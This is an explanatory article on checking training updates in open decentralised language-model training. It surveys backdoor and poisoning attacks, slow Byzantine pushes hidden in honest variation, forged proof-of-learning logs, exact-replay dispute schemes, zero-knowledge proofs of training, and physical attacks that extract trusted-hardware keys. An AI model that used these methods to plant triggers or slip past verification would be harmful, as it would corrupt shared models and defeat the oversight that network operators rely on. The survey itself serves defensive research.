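Testing a model on 10,000 random prompts estimates its failure rate to within about one percentage point, however many prompts are possible, but an attacker can make a failure as rare as they like. If the model fails on one ordinary prompt in a million, 10,000 random tests will miss the failure 99% of the time, while the attacker can type the trigger whenever they want. Cryptographers have proved that no feasible test can detect certain backdoors. A model trained entirely by one company also has untested inputs, but in an open network strangers can choose what the model does on them.

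Third, an update affects later ones. Deleting a bad answer leaves the model as it was, but after a bad update every contributor starts the next round from altered weights, so even honest updates depend on it. Subtracting the bad update a hundred rounds later doesn't remove its effect on the updates made since.

The network can keep old copies of the weights and go back to one from before the damage. This requires knowing when the damage happened, and all the work done since is lost. In Covenant-72B, going back a hundred rounds would lose about 35 hours of training by up to 20 contributors.

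Later training can weaken a backdoor without removing it, so a network can't rely on further training to repair a damaged model. Souly and colleagues tested this with a backdoor that made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. Over at least 1,700 further steps on clean text, the backdoor weakened slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poison into the data. According to *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), alignment training, which teaches a model to behave as its developers intend, deactivates earlier backdoors but does not eliminate them.

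The fourth premise is that honest updates differ widely. The cosine similarity of two updates measures how closely their directions agree. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) reports values of about 0.1 early in training, close to 0 for most of it and about −0.1 at the end. Larger models had lower values. *DiLoCo* (2023) found that when contributors' data differed in kind, going from four contributors to eight made their updates less alike. By contrast, nearly all the tokens from honest machines matched in the DiFR tests.

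Updates that point in different directions can have similar effects. For example, suppose a model has two weights, x and y, both starting at 1, and its loss is x² + y². One contributor lowers x to 0.9 and another lowers y to 0.9. Their updates are perpendicular, but each reduces the loss by 0.19. A validator that compares effects can therefore recognise useful updates that look nothing alike. This largely answers the premise for ordinary loss, but Dave's update would pass the same comparison.

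Finally, small harmful steps can add up. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020) describes attackers who hide a small push within the normal variation of honest updates. Over T rounds, a constant push grows by a factor of T, while random variation partly cancels and grows by a factor of only about √T. If the variation in each round has size 1 and the push has size 0.05, the push is invisible in any one round. Both total about 20 after 400 rounds, but after 6,400 rounds the push totals 320 and the variation only about 80. The paper proves that aggregation rules using only the current round's updates cannot reliably stop such an attack.

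The validator can use the same arithmetic for defence. If it averages each contributor's updates over many rounds, the honest variation shrinks and the constant push stands out. This works as long as the attackers keep the same identities, but Sybil attacks make identities easy to change in an open network. In a small test with three contributors over 3,000 rounds, *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (2024) found that a defence of this kind coped fairly well when one contributor attacked throughout. When the attacker's identity kept changing, training stalled short of the best solution.

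A network that fixes its training recipe and publishes its data can work around the lack of a reference and the variety among honest updates. It still has to deal with untested inputs, lasting damage and slow attacks.

### The cost of repeating the work

An update also involves much more computation than an answer. In Covenant-72B, one contributor processes about 11.8 million tokens per round. Training takes about 6 arithmetic operations per weight for each token: 2 to run the model and 4 to compute the gradients. Checking a finished answer takes only 2, because it only requires running the model.

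Replaying one round: 11.8 million × 6 × 72 billion ≈ 5.1 × 10¹⁸ operations

Checking a 1,000-token answer: 1,000 × 2 × 72 billion ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁴ operations

Verifying an update takes about 35,000 times as much computation as checking an answer. A training round takes 20 minutes on eight B200 chips, while checking an answer at the same rate of calculation would take about a thirtieth of a second. Most of the difference comes from the number of tokens, since each token takes only three times as much computation in training as in checking.

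The contributor also did 35,000 times as much work to produce the update as it would to produce an answer. In both cases, the validator does roughly as much arithmetic as the contributor did, so checking a random sample can reduce the average work of verification for both. At 0.32 replays per contributor per day, the rate in Lin and Zhang's example, a validator would repeat about one round in 210 and add half a percent to the network's computation. The amount of computation alone therefore does not explain why updates are harder to verify.

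Even if replays took no compute, an exact match would establish less for an update than for an answer. If the validator replays an answer and gets the same text, the customer knows that the agreed model wrote it. A matching replay of Alice's update shows only that she ran the right code on the data she declared, which could still be poisoned.

### Proofs that a model is accurate

Theorists have shown that it can take less data to check a learned model than to learn it. Goldwasser and colleagues study rules that give each input a yes-or-no label. A learner proposes a rule h from an agreed class of rules H, and a validator with a small sample of real cases exchanges messages with the learner to decide whether to accept it. The validator wants a rule that satisfies

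L(h) ≤ L(H) + ε

L(h) is the probability that rule h gets a random case wrong, L(H) is the lowest error that any rule in the class H can achieve, and ε is the margin the validator allows. If the learner is honest, then with probability at least 1 − δ the validator accepts a rule that meets the bound. If the learner is dishonest, then with probability at least 1 − δ the validator either rejects or accepts a rule that meets the bound. The second guarantee holds even if the learner has unlimited computing power, and neither guarantee depends on how the learner found the rule.

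The validator can easily estimate the rule's error, L(h), by trying the rule on a few random cases. If the validator already knows that some rule in the class makes no errors, it needs nothing else. Otherwise it also has to estimate L(H), the lowest error any rule in the class can achieve, because a rule with 15% error might be the best available or a very poor one. The learner can help by proving that no rule in the class does much better.

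For example, suppose the class consists of rules that call patients ill if a blood reading is above some cut-off. The learner points out that 10% of all cases are ill patients with readings below 40, and another 10% are healthy patients with readings above 60. A cut-off of 40 or more misclassifies the whole first group, and a lower one misclassifies the whole second group. So every cut-off has an error of at least 10%, and a rule with 11% error is within one percentage point of the best. The validator can confirm the sizes of the two groups from a small sample without searching for a better cut-off.

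Goldwasser and colleagues extend this to rules with d separate cut-offs. Learning such a rule takes a number of cases proportional to d, while checking it takes only about √d. With 10,000 cut-offs, checking takes roughly 100 cases and learning roughly 10,000, ignoring constants and smaller factors. The guarantee is weaker, because the accepted rule may have up to twice the lowest possible error, plus ε. They also construct another class of rules for which checking takes about as many cases as learning.

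Mutreja and Shafer (2023), in *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms*, proved that the saving is at most quadratic. The validator always needs at least about √d cases, where d is the VC dimension of the class, a measure of its complexity (the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible way). They matched this limit, without the factor of two, for rules that label an input yes if it falls inside any of d intervals. They also defined a version in which the model only has to be about as good as what a named algorithm would produce on average. This suits practical machine learning better, because its algorithms are seldom proven to find the best model in a class. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) added general tools and protocols for further classes of yes-or-no functions.

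In *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms*, Ngo and Kim (2026) removed the need for a conversation between the learner and the verifier. The learner publishes a model and a certificate once, and anyone can check them against their own data. If the check succeeds, the model is very likely valid for that person's data, even if the learner trained it on different data. The results cover algorithms that rely on the answers to a series of statistical questions about the data, which can include gradient descent. For k questions, the number of cases needed grows roughly as √k for learning and as log k for checking.

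Suppose a validator used such a certificate for one Covenant-72B round, counting the gradient of each weight at each of the 30 steps as one question. Then k is about 2.2 trillion, √k is about 1.5 million and log k is about 28, so the validator could need far less data. However, the certificate has to record an answer to every question, which at 10 bits per answer would take up 2.7 terabytes, over a thousand times the size of the update itself. The validator would also have to simulate the whole algorithm again, so the certificate would not save any computing.

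All these results concern average error, which a trigger can leave almost unchanged. Suppose one ordinary input in a billion contains Dave's trigger and the model gets every such input wrong. This raises its average error by at most 0.0000001 percentage points. A validator that allows a margin of one percentage point would accept the model, and the guarantee would still hold. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) addresses the separate problem of whether to trust a model on one particular input. In its approach, the model has to prove that its output is correct, so the validator is again checking an answer.

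## Repeating the training step to check it

A validator can detect that Dave added something to the weights without knowing his trigger. It can repeat the training he says he did and compare the result with what he sent. If he only trained, the two should match. But two machines produce slightly different weights even when both do the training correctly, so the validator has to decide how much difference to accept.

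### A log of the training run

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed that anyone who trains a model should keep a log from which others can repeat any part of the run. The log was meant for settling who owns a stolen model and for training a model with workers who might cheat.

The log holds the weights at every kth step, the training settings and a list of the examples that went into each step. It also includes a hash of those examples, a short string that anyone can compute from a file and that changes completely if the file changes at all. To check one interval, the validator loads the saved weights Wₜ, trains for k steps on the listed examples and gets its own weights W′ₜ₊ₖ. It accepts the interval if

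distance between W′ₜ₊ₖ and Wₜ₊ₖ ≤ δ

where δ is the tolerance for honest differences between machines.

Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original training, so the validator checks only the intervals in which the weights changed most. Honest training usually changes the weights gradually, and Jia and colleagues expected a forged log to contain at least one large jump. Their shorter account, *Arbitrating the integrity of stochastic gradient descent with proof-of-learning* (2021), reports that one or two checks in each epoch (a full pass through the data) exposed every forgery they tried.

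The experiments used image classifiers trained for 200 epochs of 390 steps each. If the trainer saves the weights every 10 steps and the validator checks two intervals per epoch, the validator repeats 4,000 of the 78,000 steps, or about 5%. The log then holds 7,800 sets of weights. For the smaller classifier, which has 270,000 weights, the log takes up about 8 gigabytes, whereas a single set of Covenant-72B's weights takes up 288 gigabytes.

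### How small differences grow

Jia and colleagues measured how far a repeated run drifts from the original, using the distance between two separately trained models as the unit. The error was 0.001 units when they repeated one step of the smaller classifier's training. It rose to 0.955 units when they repeated the whole run with the same starting weights and the same examples in the same order, so the copy ended up almost as far from the original as a separately trained model would be.

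Software settings that make a chip's calculations repeatable reduced the error to 0.569 units, but they slowed training and lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point. They made no difference on a larger classifier.

Answers are easier to compare than training updates because the model usually picks the same token despite small rounding differences. Training has no step that removes these differences, so every weight keeps its small error, which carries into the next calculation.

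A validator checking an answer can also restart at every position from the contributor's tokens. Weights saved every k steps give it similar restarting points in a training run, so errors build up only between saves. But a token takes a few bytes and a set of weights can take hundreds of gigabytes, so it is impractical to store many restarting points for a large model.

The tolerance has to be larger than any error an honest trainer would produce, and an attacker who shifts the weights in the same direction at every interval can use all of it. Later experiments on these classifiers set the tolerance, δ, at 0.008 units. An attacker could then move the weights a full unit in 125 of the 7,800 intervals in the run described above, if ordinary training didn't move them back.

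### Forged logs

Within months, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021) reported in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* that they could produce a valid log with much less work than honest training. They adapted a technique for fooling image classifiers, in which an attacker alters a picture slightly so that the model mislabels it. They altered training examples so that training on them seemed to lead from one saved set of weights to the next.

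Members of the original team replied in *Are adversarial examples against proof-of-learning adversarial?*, by Fang, Jia and colleagues. They accepted that a fixed tolerance was a weakness but disputed the tests by Zhang's team, which had saved the weights only every 100 steps and so needed a generous tolerance. They argued that the validator should set this interval. When they shortened it to 10 steps, the forgery failed on the harder of the two image datasets. Zhang's team had also reported errors for honest training that were about a tenth as large as those in the original experiments. Fang and colleagues took this as a sign that the logs had been made and checked on the same machine.

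The team then found forgeries of its own that took less computing. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) describes a log in which every step is so small that it passes regardless of what the replay produces, because the logged change and the replayed change are both smaller than δ. This log took almost no computing to make, and it passed even when the validator checked every interval.

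Another forgery exploits the rule for choosing which intervals to check. The forger does a few genuine training steps in each epoch and makes them the largest, so the validator checks those and skips the false ones. With five checks per epoch, the validator never selected a false step. Choosing intervals at random would expose a log that was mostly false, but could easily miss one with only a few false intervals.

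Fang and colleagues suggested a tolerance that shrinks with the size of the step:

‖g − g′‖ < α × min(‖g‖, ‖g′‖)

Here g is the weight change recorded in the log, g′ is the change the validator computes, and the double bars stand for length. With α set to 1, this rule stopped every attack known at the time. It still allows an angle of almost 60 degrees between the two changes, because they form a triangle with their difference, and the rule only requires the difference to be the shortest side.

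They concluded that nobody could yet prove such a check secure. A proof would require answering two open questions: how much noise honest training produces at each step, and whether someone who already has the final weights can find a route to them that takes less computation than training.

### Making honest machines agree exactly

If honest machines always produced identical weights, the validator would need no tolerance. It could compare hashes of the weights and treat any difference as an error or cheating.

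Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, achieved this on three types of Nvidia graphics card. Their software does the arithmetic with 64-bit numbers and rounds the output of each layer to 32 bits. The differences between machines are in the last few digits, so rounding usually removes them.

Two machines can still get different results after rounding if a value falls close to a rounding boundary. If the software rounded to whole numbers, for example, a machine that calculated 2.4999 would get 2 and one that calculated 2.5001 would get 3. The trainer therefore records which way it rounded such values, and the auditor rounds them the same way.

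With this record, every pair of cards produced identical weights. Srivastava and colleagues tested it on an image classifier with 23 million weights and on GPT-2, an early language model with 117 million. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long.

The main drawback is the size of the record of rounding choices. For GPT-2, it took up about 20 megabytes for each step of only 512 tokens. If the record grows with the amount of text and the size of the layers, one contributor's round in Covenant-72B would generate tens of terabytes to check a 2-gigabyte update. Nearly all of it would go unused, since the GPT-2 auditor needed only about 21 entries per step out of roughly 92 million, but nobody could tell in advance which ones.

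A dishonest trainer could record false rounding choices, which the auditor would then copy. With n borderline values, the trainer could choose among 2ⁿ models. But all of these models come from the agreed data and settings, and n is small, so Srivastava and colleagues argue that the trainer couldn't plant a backdoor of its choice this way. They leave open exactly what such a trainer could achieve.

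*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) removes the need for the record by fixing the order of the arithmetic. Machines get different results for 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 only when they add the numbers in different orders. The paper's software library, RepOps, makes every chip add the terms of each sum in the same order. The chip can still work on many sums at once, so it keeps most of its speed.

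The slowdown depends heavily on the model and the chip. Training a 1-billion-parameter Llama model took 67% longer on an A100 chip but 374% longer on the smaller T4. Training an adapter for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model took 126% longer on a larger A100.

As described, RepOps also works only with 32-bit arithmetic and a single graphics chip. Large models usually train at lower precision to save time and memory, and each contributor to Covenant-72B was expected to have eight chips. Arun and colleagues think the same approach would work across several chips, but they had not built a version that does.

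### Settling a dispute over one operation

Once honest results match exactly, a network can have two contributors do the same training and compare hashes of their results. If the hashes differ, Verde lets a referee find out who is wrong, even if the referee lacks the computing power to train the model.

Suppose a network pays Dave and another contributor, Erin, to run the same 8,000 training steps. Erin runs them honestly, but Dave adds his trigger at step 5,213. Both save the weights every 400 steps and keep a hash of each saved set.

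Their final hashes differ, so the referee asks for all 20. The hashes agree up to step 5,200 and disagree at step 5,600. Dave and Erin each repeat those 400 steps, taking a hash every 20 steps, and the new hashes first disagree at step 5,220. They then repeat the 20 steps ending there, taking a hash after each one, and the referee finds that the hashes first disagree after step 5,213. Dave can't avoid detection by training honestly the second time, because his new hashes would no longer lead to the weights he submitted.

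The referee then examines step 5,213, which consists of many operations, such as multiplying two matrices or updating one block of weights. For each operation, Dave and Erin each send a hash of the operation, its inputs and its outputs. The referee compares the two lists in order until it finds the first operation whose hashes differ.

If the two parties disagree about which operation comes next, the referee looks it up in the published description of the model. If they disagree about an input, the referee traces it back to the starting weights or an earlier operation. Both parties have already agreed on that source, so only one of them can show that their version of the input came from it.

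If the participants agree on the operation and its inputs but report different outputs, the referee does that one calculation itself. This takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model, and if that is still too much, the referee can split a large operation into smaller ones. Gensyn, the company behind the system, suggests in its announcement, *Verde*, that the referee could be a program on a blockchain or a jury of other participants.

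Dave and Erin each repeated 421 steps, a little over 5% of the original training. Saving the weights more often leaves fewer steps to repeat but takes more storage. For an 8-billion-parameter model, Arun and colleagues put the storage at a few hundred gigabytes with 20 saved sets of weights and a few terabytes with 100.

Doing the training twice adds more computing time than RepOps does. If RepOps also makes each contributor take 67% longer, the network uses about 3.3 times as much computing time as ordinary training. Arun and colleagues estimate that a cryptographic proof takes at least 10,000 times as much computing as the training itself. A network could reduce the repeated work by duplicating only a random sample of it.

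The referee accepts the right result as long as one of the contributors is honest. If Dave and Erin are the same person, their hashes match and no dispute begins. Assigning partners at random makes this less likely. A party that controls a quarter of the identities in a large network will control every member of about one in 16 random pairs and one in 64 random groups of three. Each extra partner requires another full training run.

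### Replaying only the last layers

An auditor can also save computing by repeating only part of each step. *Pots* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for this called Proof-of-Training-Steps. Training computes gradients from the last layer backwards, so an auditor that needs only the last few layers can stop early. The auditor takes the trainer's starting weights, keeps the early layers fixed, trains the late ones on the declared examples and measures how far its result is from the trainer's. Repeated honest runs show how much difference to allow.

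Seddik and colleagues tested the check on four models that other companies had already trained, with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. The trainer claimed to have used clean examples but had poisoned some of them so that the model would refuse harmless requests containing a trigger. At its fastest, the check took about a third as long as a training step.

In three of the four models, poisoning 10% of the examples produced a clear change in the final layer. In Llama-3.2-1B, the change was clear only when half of the examples were poisoned, even though with 10% poisoned the model already refused 56% of requests with the trigger. Checking a few more layers made the 10% attack visible.

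The trainer also tried adding up to three secret training steps on poisoned examples. This made cheating easier to detect, because three extra steps more than tripled the distance between the trainer's weights and the auditor's.

The method works best over a single step, where the auditor's late layers match an honest trainer's because both calculate their gradients from the same starting weights. After that, the trainer's early layers have changed and the auditor's have not, so their late layers diverge even if nobody cheats. Seddik and colleagues found that detection got worse as they went from one step to four, and a contributor to Covenant-72B takes 30 steps before sending anything.

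The auditor also needs the same hardware as the trainer. The method works poorly for LoRA adapters because they usually leave the final layer unchanged. The auditor never looks at the early layers, so a contributor could train honestly and then alter only those. The experiments did not include this attack, but the check as described would accept the altered update.

### Random checks among strangers

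Contributors to a network can also check one another instead of relying on a central auditor. *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues, 2021) describes such a system for training on public data, in which the contributors average their gradients after every step.

A public random seed determines which examples each contributor uses. Every contributor publishes a hash of its gradient before the averaging begins, which also prevents anyone from copying a neighbour's gradient. After the step, the group draws a random number that no member can predict or control. The group uses this number to pick a few contributors as checkers and to decide whose gradient each one will recalculate. The checkers do this instead of their own training for one step.

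If a checker reports a mismatch, everyone else repeats the calculation. The group then expels the contributor if the gradient was wrong, or the checker if the gradient was right. The group also limits how far any one gradient can shift the average, because an attacker may do some damage before anyone checks its work.

Gorbunov and colleagues trained a small image classifier with 16 contributors, seven of them malicious. The attackers behaved well for 1,000 steps and then all attacked at once, using various methods. The group usually expelled all of them within about 150 steps. With one checker per step, the model recovered from every attack except one, in which the attackers coordinated small changes that looked like normal variation. With two checkers, which took an eighth of the group's computing power, the model recovered from that one too.

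These checks work well against attackers who cheat repeatedly. If each step has two checkers and malicious checkers never report anyone, an attacker has about a 7% chance of being caught at each step and about a 10% chance of lasting 30 steps. An attacker who cheats only once escapes detection about 93% of the time, and then only the limit on each gradient protects the model.

The system also requires more than half of the contributors to be honest, and one party could get around this by creating many identities (a Sybil attack). Newcomers therefore have to calculate gradients correctly for many steps in a row before the group uses any of their work, so a party that wants ten identities has to do ten times the computing.

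Comparing hashes works only if honestly computed gradients match to the last digit, so the contributors need either matching hardware or something like RepOps. They also need every input to the calculation, which in this system means the shared weights, the public data and the seed, all of which everyone has.

### What the contributor's machine remembers

Contributors to Covenant-72B also use information that exists only on their own machines. Lidin and colleagues give the rule by which each contributor turns its training into an update:

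sent update = compress(β × leftover + Δ)

new leftover = β × leftover + Δ − sent update

Δ is the pseudo-gradient from the current round, the leftover is what compression held back in earlier rounds, and β is 0.95.

Suppose a model has only two weights and each contributor sends only the larger change. A contributor has a leftover of 0 for the first weight and 0.04 for the second. This round's training gives changes of 0.03 and 0.01. Adding 95% of the leftover makes them 0.03 and 0.048, so the contributor sends 0.048 for the second weight and nothing for the first. A validator that repeats the training perfectly but doesn't have the leftover gets 0.03 for the first weight and nothing for the second. The two updates change different weights, even though both machines did the training correctly.

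The validator has the same problem with AdamW's running averages, which help determine how far each local step moves each weight.

Asking the contributor for this information creates a new way to cheat. In the example, a contributor who wanted to send a change of 0.5 for the second weight could claim a leftover of about 0.516. The replay would then give exactly 0.5, and the validator would accept the change.

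The network could prevent this by making each contributor publish a hash of its leftovers and AdamW's averages at the end of every round. But a false leftover would cause a mismatch only in the round where the contributor first declared it, because every later round would follow correctly from it. If validators repeated one round in 210, they would miss the lie 99.5% of the time.

Uploading the leftovers and averages would also take far longer than the round itself. Two contributors, like Dave and Erin, could avoid the upload by doing the same work from the day they joined, so that each builds up its own copy. But they would have to duplicate every round, including the ones nobody plans to check.

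A replay would take less computation if there were fewer local steps. Psyche Consilience, the earlier run with approved contributors, used a method designed to exchange compressed changes after every step, according to Lidin and colleagues. A validator there would repeat one step instead of 30, but contributors would have to communicate far more often.

### Fixing the data in advance

A replay takes the list of training examples as given. If a contributor can choose the examples after deciding what update it wants, it can look for some that produce that update, because different data can lead to the same change in the weights. Zhang's forgery relied on being able to choose examples this way.

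Fang and colleagues therefore want trainers to submit a hash of all their data along with the log. A forger would then have to prepare examples for the whole run, rather than invent them later for the few steps the validator picks. They also recommend a timestamp on the log, so that nobody can copy it and claim to have finished first. The public seed in Gorbunov's system is stricter because it leaves contributors no choice of data.

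With exact replay and assigned data, a validator that checked every round would catch Alice, Carol and Dave, but it would also reject Bob's improved update.

If contributors bring their own data, as hospitals do, a malicious contributor can pass the replay check by publishing the hash of her poisoned documents in advance and training on exactly those documents. The replay proves that she used them, but not that they are harmless. Public data can also contain poisoned documents if an attacker posted them on the web before the network collected its text, and an honest contributor who trains on them will pass every replay.

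## Cryptographic proofs, trusted hardware and updates kept secret

A zero-knowledge proof of training lets a validator check an update without replaying the training or seeing the data, which might be records that a hospital isn't allowed to share. The contributor publishes a commitment to its data and starting weights, trains the model, and then proves that the update was calculated correctly from them.

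Such a proof could also cover the leftovers and running averages on the contributor's machine. These start at zero when the contributor joins, so it can commit to them then and prove after each round that the new values follow from the old ones. The contributor couldn't invent a leftover, and it wouldn't have to upload hundreds of gigabytes for someone else to check.

### One training step in zkDL

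Sun, Bai and colleagues (2023) built such a proof in *zkDL* for simple neural networks, whose layers multiply matrices and then apply a function called ReLU. ReLU changes negative numbers to zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged.

The contributor works with integers, as in proofs of answers. During training, it keeps all the intermediate values, including each layer's outputs and gradients. It then commits to these values and proves that they satisfy the training equations.

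Most of those equations come from multiplying matrices, and every entry in a matrix product is a sum. The proof handles sums with a method called sumcheck. Suppose the contributor claims that the formula f(x, y) = 1 + 2x + 3xy adds up to 11 over the four cases where x and y are each 0 or 1. The validator could work out all four, but a real sum may have billions of terms. Instead, the two sides go through one short round for each variable:

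1. The contributor adds up over y and sends the result, 2 + 7x. The validator checks that its values at x = 0 and x = 1, which are 2 and 9, add up to 11. It then picks a random x, say 4, where the result is 30.
2. The contributor sends f(4, y), which is 9 + 12y. The validator checks that the values at y = 0 and y = 1, which are 9 and 21, add up to 30. It picks a random y, say 5, and gets 69.
3. The contributor uses its commitment to prove that f(4, 5) really is 69.

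A contributor who claimed 12 would have to send a false line in the first round, such as 2 + 8x. This agrees with the true line only at x = 0, so at almost any other random value the contributor has another false number to defend, and this continues until the rounds run out. In practice the validator picks from about 2²⁵⁴ numbers, so the chance that it picks one where the two lines agree is negligible. A sum of a billion terms takes only 30 rounds.

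ReLU needs different treatment because "keep it if it is positive" is neither addition nor multiplication. For every number z that goes into a ReLU, the contributor also commits to its size z′ and to a sign s, which is 1 if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Training is then correct at that point if

z = z′(2s − 1), a = z′s and h = gs

where a is the ReLU's output, g is the gradient that arrives from the next layer and h is the gradient that goes back to the previous one. For z = −3, the size is 3 and the sign is 0, so the equations give −3, 0 and 0, as they should. The validator combines all three with a random number r:

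(z − z′(2s − 1)) + r(a − z′s) + r²(h − gs) = 0

If any bracket isn't zero, at most two values of r satisfy the equation. The contributor also has to prove that s is 0 or 1 and that z′ isn't negative; otherwise, it could choose a false pair that fits.

Once the contributor has committed to the sizes and signs, it no longer has to prove the layers in the order it computed them. It can combine the same operation from many layers and training steps into one large sum, and doubling the number of terms adds only one round to the proof.

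Sun and colleagues tested this on a network with 10 million weights that trained on 64 small pictures at a time. On one A100 chip, proving the operations one after another took 49 seconds per step. Stacking the layers within each step reduced this to 6.2 seconds, and stacking 16 steps reduced it to 0.84 seconds. Larger stacks made the proofs smaller but saved no more time because the chip ran out of memory. The University of Waterloo's *Zero-knowledge Deep Learning*, a page about the project, gives a much longer time of one minute per update.

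### Longer runs and larger models

In zkDL, the total size of the proofs still grows with the length of the run. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presents Kaizen, a system that avoids this growth because each new proof also proves that the previous one was valid. The contributor needs to send only the latest proof, which stays the same size however long the training lasts. However, each training step takes 15 minutes to prove.

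In *zkLoRA*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) extended proofs of training to language models with up to 13 billion parameters by proving only the training of a LoRA adapter. The proof must still cover every calculation through the original weights. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* puts the proving time at about a thousand times as long as the training step. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the proof uses 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, and it fits on an 80-gigabyte chip only because the software handles one layer at a time.

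*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) also covers adapters, and ties the proof to the data's source and to rules about how the data can be used. It is faster than zkLoRA, but it's hard to say by how much without its model size, which *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* lists as not reported.

| System | What one step trains | Proving time per step | Data to send | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
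| zkDL (Sun and colleagues) | 10 million weights, 64 pictures | 0.86 seconds, in stacks of 1,024 steps | 8.7 kilobytes per step | 0.19 seconds per step |
| Kaizen (Abbaszadeh and colleagues) | 10 million weights, 16 pictures | 15 minutes | 1.63 megabytes for the whole run | 0.13 seconds |
| zkLoRA (Liao and colleagues) | Adapter on a 13-billion-parameter model, one text | 249 seconds, plus 554 for commitments | 233 megabytes of commitments | 3.7 seconds |
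| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | Small adapter, 2,048 tokens | 16.8 seconds | 4.1 megabytes for the whole run | 0.18 seconds |

A contributor to Covenant-72B trains on 5,760 passages in a 20-minute round. At 249 seconds per passage, proofs for all of them would take more than 16 days on one A100, not counting the commitments. The 249-second figure is for an adapter on a model less than a fifth the size of Covenant-72B.

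*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids this overhead by proving how well a finished model performs, without proving how it was trained. The trainer commits to the weights before an auditor chooses the test text, so the trainer can't tune the model to it. The trainer then proves the model's loss on that text. For 512 tokens, proving the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion. Longer training doesn't make the proof slower.

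This is an effect check, and it's most useful when the weights are secret, because a validator that has the weights can compute the loss itself in much less time. Either way, the result covers only the text the auditor chose, so it can miss Dave's backdoor.

### A blueprint for frontier training

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes a way to prove facts about the training of the largest models. It is intended for governments that might want to check how much computing a company used or what data it trained on. The paper estimates that the company would pay about 2% to 10% extra for training, and that a deployable proof of concept is about 36 months away. It cites an earlier estimate that put the overhead of proving a training run at about 500,000 times.

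The company would first publish hashes of its data, its starting weights and a description of the training procedure. During training, it would hash six sets of intermediate values in each layer at every step, while the auditor's own devices hashed the traffic between machines. The auditor could then pick a step and ask about, say, 4,605 random entries in one set of values. The company would repeat the step from saved weights and prove that each of those entries follows from the values it had already hashed.

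Proving only a sample saves most of the work, but a proof that samples every layer of one step of a 405-billion-parameter model would take about seven hours on 1,024 graphics chips at the speed the proposal assumes. The auditor would therefore check few steps this way. Unlike zkDL, the proof would cover the chips' actual floating-point arithmetic, including rounding.

A sample of 4,605 entries is almost certain to expose a change that affects 1% of all entries, but has only about a 4.5% chance of exposing one that affects one entry in 100,000. The low chance of catching such small changes matters more for a network guarding against backdoors than for a government counting computing power.

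Nobody has built the system in the blueprint, and its performance figures are targets. The blueprint lists thirteen open problems. The riskiest is that nobody has yet produced a zero-knowledge proof of a language model's gradient calculation in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, even for a model with a million weights. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues write that a fundamental obstacle to such a proof would force them to redesign the system. The system's overhead also depends on making training exactly repeatable, which added an overhead of 1.6% to 8.2% on a 7-billion-parameter model running on eight chips. One common way of dividing a model among chips doesn't yet allow exact repeatability without a large loss of speed.

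The design also assumes that the auditor can observe every link between the company's machines. Otherwise, the company could publish a consistent set of hashes for training that never happened. The auditor would install its own devices on the cables or rely on network cards that sign their reports.

That assumption doesn't suit a network of anonymous contributors, who could unplug an auditor's device at home or run the training on another machine. The device may also have little to observe. A contributor to Covenant-72B trains alone for 30 steps, and the traffic among its eight chips stays inside one machine, where the blueprint's devices can't observe it. Only the finished update leaves the machine, and the validator already has that. The thirteen open problems include training across several sites with different owners and supporting many types of chip.

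The hashes and random challenges could also be used in an open network, but they would deter less cheating there. An anonymous contributor who is caught can come back under another name, whereas a company has to answer to its government.

### What a trusted chip signs

Some processors have a trusted execution environment, a protected area whose contents even the owner of the machine isn't supposed to be able to read or change. When a program starts there, the hardware computes a hash of it and signs the hash with a secret key. Sending this signed report to someone else as evidence of which program is running is called remote attestation.

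Nvidia's data-centre graphics chips can do the same. According to *EnclaveX* (2026), the chip creates a signing key when it starts up and certifies it with another key built into the device. The report includes a random number from the person requesting it, so nobody can reuse an old report. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a full check that combines a report from the main processor with one from the graphics chip and encrypts the connection between them.

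If a network accepted updates only from attested copies of its official software, Dave couldn't add a trigger to the weights after training. The validator could check the attestation in a fraction of a second and wouldn't have to repeat any training. But the validator would have to trust the manufacturer to guard its keys and build the hardware correctly. It would also have to trust the software, since the attestation report shows which program started but not whether that program has bugs.

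Many home machines can't use Nvidia's system. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) explains that the system requires data-centre parts and doesn't cover consumer cards, which most contributors to Pluralis-8B used.

A more serious problem is that the contributor has physical access to the machine. In autumn 2025, researchers published several attacks that put a small device between a server's processor and its memory. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of Ritual, which builds on this hardware, describes two of them. WireTap needed less than $1,000 of equipment and 45 minutes to extract a signing key from an Intel server. The researchers used a forged report to join a blockchain's test network, which then sent them a secret meant only for trusted machines. TEE.fail did much the same to newer servers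 in about 15 minutes.

TEE.fail also affects AMD's processors. SecurityWeek reports that the stolen keys can undermine Nvidia's system as well, letting an attacker run AI software without protection while it still appears protected. A dishonest contributor could then run altered training software and sign its updates as if they came from the official version.

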